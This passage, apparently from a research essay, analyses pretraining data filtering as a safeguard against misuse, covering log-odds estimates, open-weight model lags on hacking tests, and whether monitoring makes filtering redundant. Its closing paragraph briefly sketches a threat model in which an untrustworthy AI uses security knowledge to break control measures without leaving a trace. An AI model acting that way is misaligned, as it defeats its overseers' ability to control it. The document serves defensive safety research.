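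The share closed can mislead when read without the underlying scores. If thinking raises the filtered model from 30% to 45% and the twin from 60% to 75%, the share closed is 33%, but the gap between them is still 30 points. The share is also imprecise when the gap is small. With 400 questions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2% to 20% for the smallest model in the table, and from about 50% to 70% for the largest.

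The measure also misses anything a model infers during training, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities, because those inferences raise its score even when it answers without thinking. In the table, the score without thinking rises from 2% to 10% as the filtered models grow. The researchers could test whether scattered clues cause this rise by training another filtered model with the clues removed as well.

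Easy questions cause the most serious error, because the gap can shrink when the twin has almost no room to improve. Suppose the twin scores 96% at 10 billion parameters and 98% at 30 billion, while the filtered model improves from 60% to 80%. The gap halves, from 36 points to 18. On harder questions, the same twin might rise from 40% to 65% and the filtered model from 15% to 30%, so the gap grows from 25 points to 35. Researchers can avoid this error by including questions of many difficulties and comparing models only on those that the twin answers correctly between about 20% and 80% of the time. Writing such questions about a harmless subject may be the hardest part of the experiment for frontier models, which can now prove theorems no person had proved.

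## Whether removal is worth most in weaker models

Nobody has published an experiment like the one with knots, so the forecast still rests mainly on an argument about three levels of strength:

1. A very weak model is harmless whether or not it has the dangerous knowledge.
2. A middling model is dangerous only if it has the knowledge.
3. A very strong model is dangerous even without it.
4. Removal therefore protects most in middling models, and protects less as models get stronger.

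Readers of O'Brien's posts on LessWrong have made parts of this argument. One thought that a truly general intelligence that knew chemistry and biology would easily work out how to make explosives or biological weapons. Another accepted that a superintelligence could infer much without the filtered text, but hoped that its absence would stall a less capable system and give people more time to stop it. A reader of Wei's post disputed the third premise, replying to another reader's suggestion that stronger models can infer what a filter removed by saying that there seemed to be no evidence for this.

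### Testing the premises

Whether a weak model is harmless depends on how many tries an attacker gets. A model that succeeds 2% of the time is nearly useless if each failure takes a month of laboratory work, but 100 independent tries would give it an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. In hacking, tries can be very cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice failed attempts, so real attackers would get fewer tries before being noticed.

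The second premise has some support from small models, which scored close to chance after filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use dangerous information once it was in the prompt, so a middling model effectively has any knowledge its user or search tool can supply. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective in a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, so the result doesn't show that gpt-oss was too strong for filtering to work.

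The third premise is most plausible for mathematics and software, where models can check their own work. It has much less support in biology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But those models were tested with their knowledge intact, so the results don't show how well they would do without it. A single model could therefore be "very strong" at hacking and "middling" at making a pathogen.

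### What a fixed loss does at different strengths

The argument also depends on how much removal changes a model's chance of success at each level. A simple way to describe that change uses *log-odds*. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, its odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this kind of scale to compare 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$, with a slope $\alpha$ for each benchmark:

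$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\,(C - D)$$

If removal lowers a model's capability in a subject by a fixed amount, it also lowers the log-odds on any one test by a fixed amount. Ho and colleagues did not study removal, and nobody has measured whether the loss is fixed. The table assumes a fixed loss of 2.

| Twin's success rate | After removal | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
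| 2% | 0.3% | 1.7 | 86% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 8.5 | 85% |
| 50% | 12% | 38 | 76% |
| 73% | 27% | 46 | 63% |
| 90% | 55% | 35 | 39% |
| 98% | 87% | 11 | 11% |

Removal is equally strong in every row, but the loss in points rises and then falls, as the argument about middling models predicts. The gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin can therefore shrink even if the filtered model rederives none of the removed knowledge. A smaller gap can still mean less safety, because an attacker whose filtered model succeeds 87% of the time would gain little from an unfiltered one that succeeds 98% of the time.

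Where removal protects most also depends on how we measure it. The drop in success rate, in percentage points, is largest when the twin succeeds 73% of the time, but as a share of successes it is largest in the weakest models. If an attacker can make 100 independent tries, removal cuts the chance of at least one success from 87% to 24% in the weakest model in the table, while the strongest is still almost certain to succeed at least once.

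The loss may not be fixed. If it grew with model strength, as the small scaling experiments suggest, a model at 98% might lose 4 in log-odds and fall to 47%. If a strong model could rederive most of the missing knowledge, it might lose only 0.5 and fall only to 97%. The dispute over the strong form of the forecast is about which of these happens.

### Converting the Kimi scores

In Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing the security data lowered the model's score on the exploit test from 90.5% to 81%, or from 2.25 to 1.45 in log-odds. The same loss of 0.80 in log-odds would lower a score of 50% to 31%, a drop of 19 points instead of 9.5. It would lower the score of K3, the model's predecessor, from 33% to 18%.

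The removal also undid more of K3.1 Pro's progress over K3 than appears from the raw scores. With its security data, K3.1 Pro was 2.95 above K3 in log-odds, so the removal reversed about 27% of that gain, compared with a sixth of the gain in points.

However, the 0.80 is very uncertain. The four scores that Constantin reports, including 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18). If the test had only 21 tasks, the model completed two fewer after the removal. Assuming the two versions' results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −1.0 to 2.6, which includes both no effect and a loss bigger than the one in the table.

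### How much time removal might buy

A compute slowdown can be turned into a delay. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ a year, a filtered model with a slowdown of $S$ is as good as an unfiltered one that used the same compute this many years earlier:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln S}{\ln g}$$

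Ho and colleagues' central estimate of $g$ is 6. With that value, Rathi and Radford's 30-fold slowdown for document filtering corresponds to a delay of about 1.9 years, and their 7,000-fold slowdown for token removal corresponds to about 4.9 years.

Developers also use more compute each year, which shortens the delay. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, and that multiplying compute by $e$ (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units. A year of frontier progress is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by $e^{0.55/0.168}$, or about 26. The table shows how much the delay depends on the pace.

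| Yearly improvement, as a multiple of compute | Delay for a slowdown of 30 | Delay for a slowdown of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 6 (better algorithms only) | 1.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 26 (better algorithms and more compute) | 1.0 year | 2.7 years |
| 50 | 0.9 years | 2.3 years |

Ho and colleagues' own range for algorithms alone runs from 1 to 50, and at 1 a filtered model with fixed compute would never catch up. The calculation also makes several assumptions:

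- **The slowdown carries over to other models and subjects.** Rathi and Radford measured it for medicine, in a model with 1.8 billion parameters.
- **Loss is a good guide to ability.** Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. That later training could make the delay in ability shorter or longer than the delay in loss.
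- **Progress is steady.** Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale of compute, because they lack the data to check. They also found signs that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. AI may now be accelerating it further, but outsiders have little to go on. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.
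- **Nobody fills the gap.** An attacker who retrains the model or gives it the missing documents doesn't have to wait.
- **Better algorithms leave the slowdown unchanged.** Rathi and Radford warn that a model that learns efficiently might need only a few mislabelled examples. If better algorithms also halved the slowdown every year, a filtered model would reach the level of today's unfiltered one in 1.4 or 3.6 years, instead of 1.9 or 4.9.

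The Kimi results point to a much shorter delay. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and, with its security data, gained 2.95 in log-odds. At that pace, a loss of 0.80 equals less than a month of progress. The two calculations measure different things, though, because Moonshot did not repeat the pretraining for K3.1 Pro. The model's gains also came from a large increase in reinforcement learning, which may be hard to repeat every three months.

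### How far open-weight models trail

The argument about middling models gives weak support for removal in open-weight models, because the best of these are only slightly weaker than the best closed models and are improving quickly.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. It was still the leading open-weight model on December 3, when it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases trailed by two to six months.

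Other measures of general ability give similar figures. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months over the period from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

The lag in hacking appears to be somewhat longer. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the open-weight GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of hacking tests. Estimates of the lag also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

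All these lags start from the release of a public closed model, though a company may have had an equally strong private one earlier. For misuse by the public, the release date is probably the right starting point.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good open ones. Removal could lengthen that time, but only if every developer of a comparable open model does it. Otherwise attackers can choose a rival model that is better at hacking, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

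Open models are also moving quickly through the middle range of ability. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, reached step 11. Leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. By October, K3.1 Pro sometimes completed a whole attack.

The log-odds model gives a rough estimate of how long AI models stay in the middle range. With a fixed loss of 2 in log-odds, removal lowers a model's success rate by at least 20 points when its twin's success rate is between 24% and 96%, a range of 4.3 in log-odds. At the pace of improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro, successive models would cross that range in four or five months. This estimate extrapolates from one small test, but it suggests that a developer who removes hacking knowledge because its model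 is in the middle range may soon have a successor that is above it.

### Where removal could still matter in strong models

Open-weight models are the clearest case, because the developer can't monitor them, block requests or ban users. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most make that retraining laborious. Filtering does this better than most methods. But its protection may weaken over time even if nobody changes the weights, since people can connect an old model to new search tools.

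O'Brien now worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and that his own paper made it look better than it is. He thinks open-weight models need a way to stop them from learning the dangerous subject later or reasoning about it in a prompt. In his view, developers can't achieve this by doing more of what they already do, because the necessary science is missing.

Removal might also protect against unskilled users, who may not know what to search for or when an answer is wrong. An expert can give the model a paper containing the removed knowledge and notice when the model misreads it. This protection weakens as agents get better at finding and checking sources themselves.

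In 2025 O'Brien argued that a model adds little for an attacker who already has a search tool. By autumn 2026 he called this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. He wrote that although he knows how to code, he still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that automate his experiments. If a strong model helps mainly by doing the work, removing facts from it takes away only part of its help, even for a beginner.

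In *subjects that need experiments*, a small loss at each step can add up. If removal lowers the chance of getting a step right on the first try from 98% to 87%, the chance of getting ten steps right in a row falls from 82% to 25%. If the filtered model can check each step and retry it once, its chance rises to 84%, slightly better than its unfiltered twin's chance without retries. Retries are much slower in a laboratory than in hacking, so removal could keep much of its value in biology after losing most of it in hacking, provided that the remaining text doesn't contain the results of the experiments.

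### Whether good supervision makes removal redundant

Finally, removal may still be useful as one safeguard among several. A reader of Wei's post argued against this, saying that monitoring good enough to catch a model looking up dangerous knowledge makes even a perfect filter unnecessary. Likewise, the reader argued, a developer who could train a model not to seek out the knowledge could equally well train it not to misuse knowledge it already had.

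Monitoring is never perfect, and filtering can stop some of the dangerous requests it misses. How many filtering stops depends on whether the two safeguards fail on the same people. Suppose monitoring misses 10 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, and filtering halves the chance that a model helps someone who can't supply the missing text. If none of the ten people can supply it, about five get help. But people who get past monitoring are likely to be unusually skilled. If eight of the ten can supply the text themselves, about nine get help: those eight and one of the other two.

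Filtering and monitoring can also strengthen each other if, as Rathi and Radford argue, a filtered model's longer reasoning gives monitoring more to detect. If monitoring missed 1% of short answers but only 0.1% of long investigations, filtering would cut successful requests to a tenth, even if the filtered model always found the answer. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect in a strong model.

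The redundancy argument is strongest for a closed model with very good monitoring and a subject that overlaps heavily with useful science. If monitoring misses only one harmful request in 10,000, using removal to halve that rate may not justify making the model worse at biology. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight or stolen models, which run without the developer's monitoring.

It is also weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. O'Brien has suggested filtering out knowledge of hacking because many proposed methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI depend on computer security. A model that already knows how to break those controls could plan an attack without leaving much trace. One that had to look up the method or work it out in writing would have to do so while the controls were still in place.
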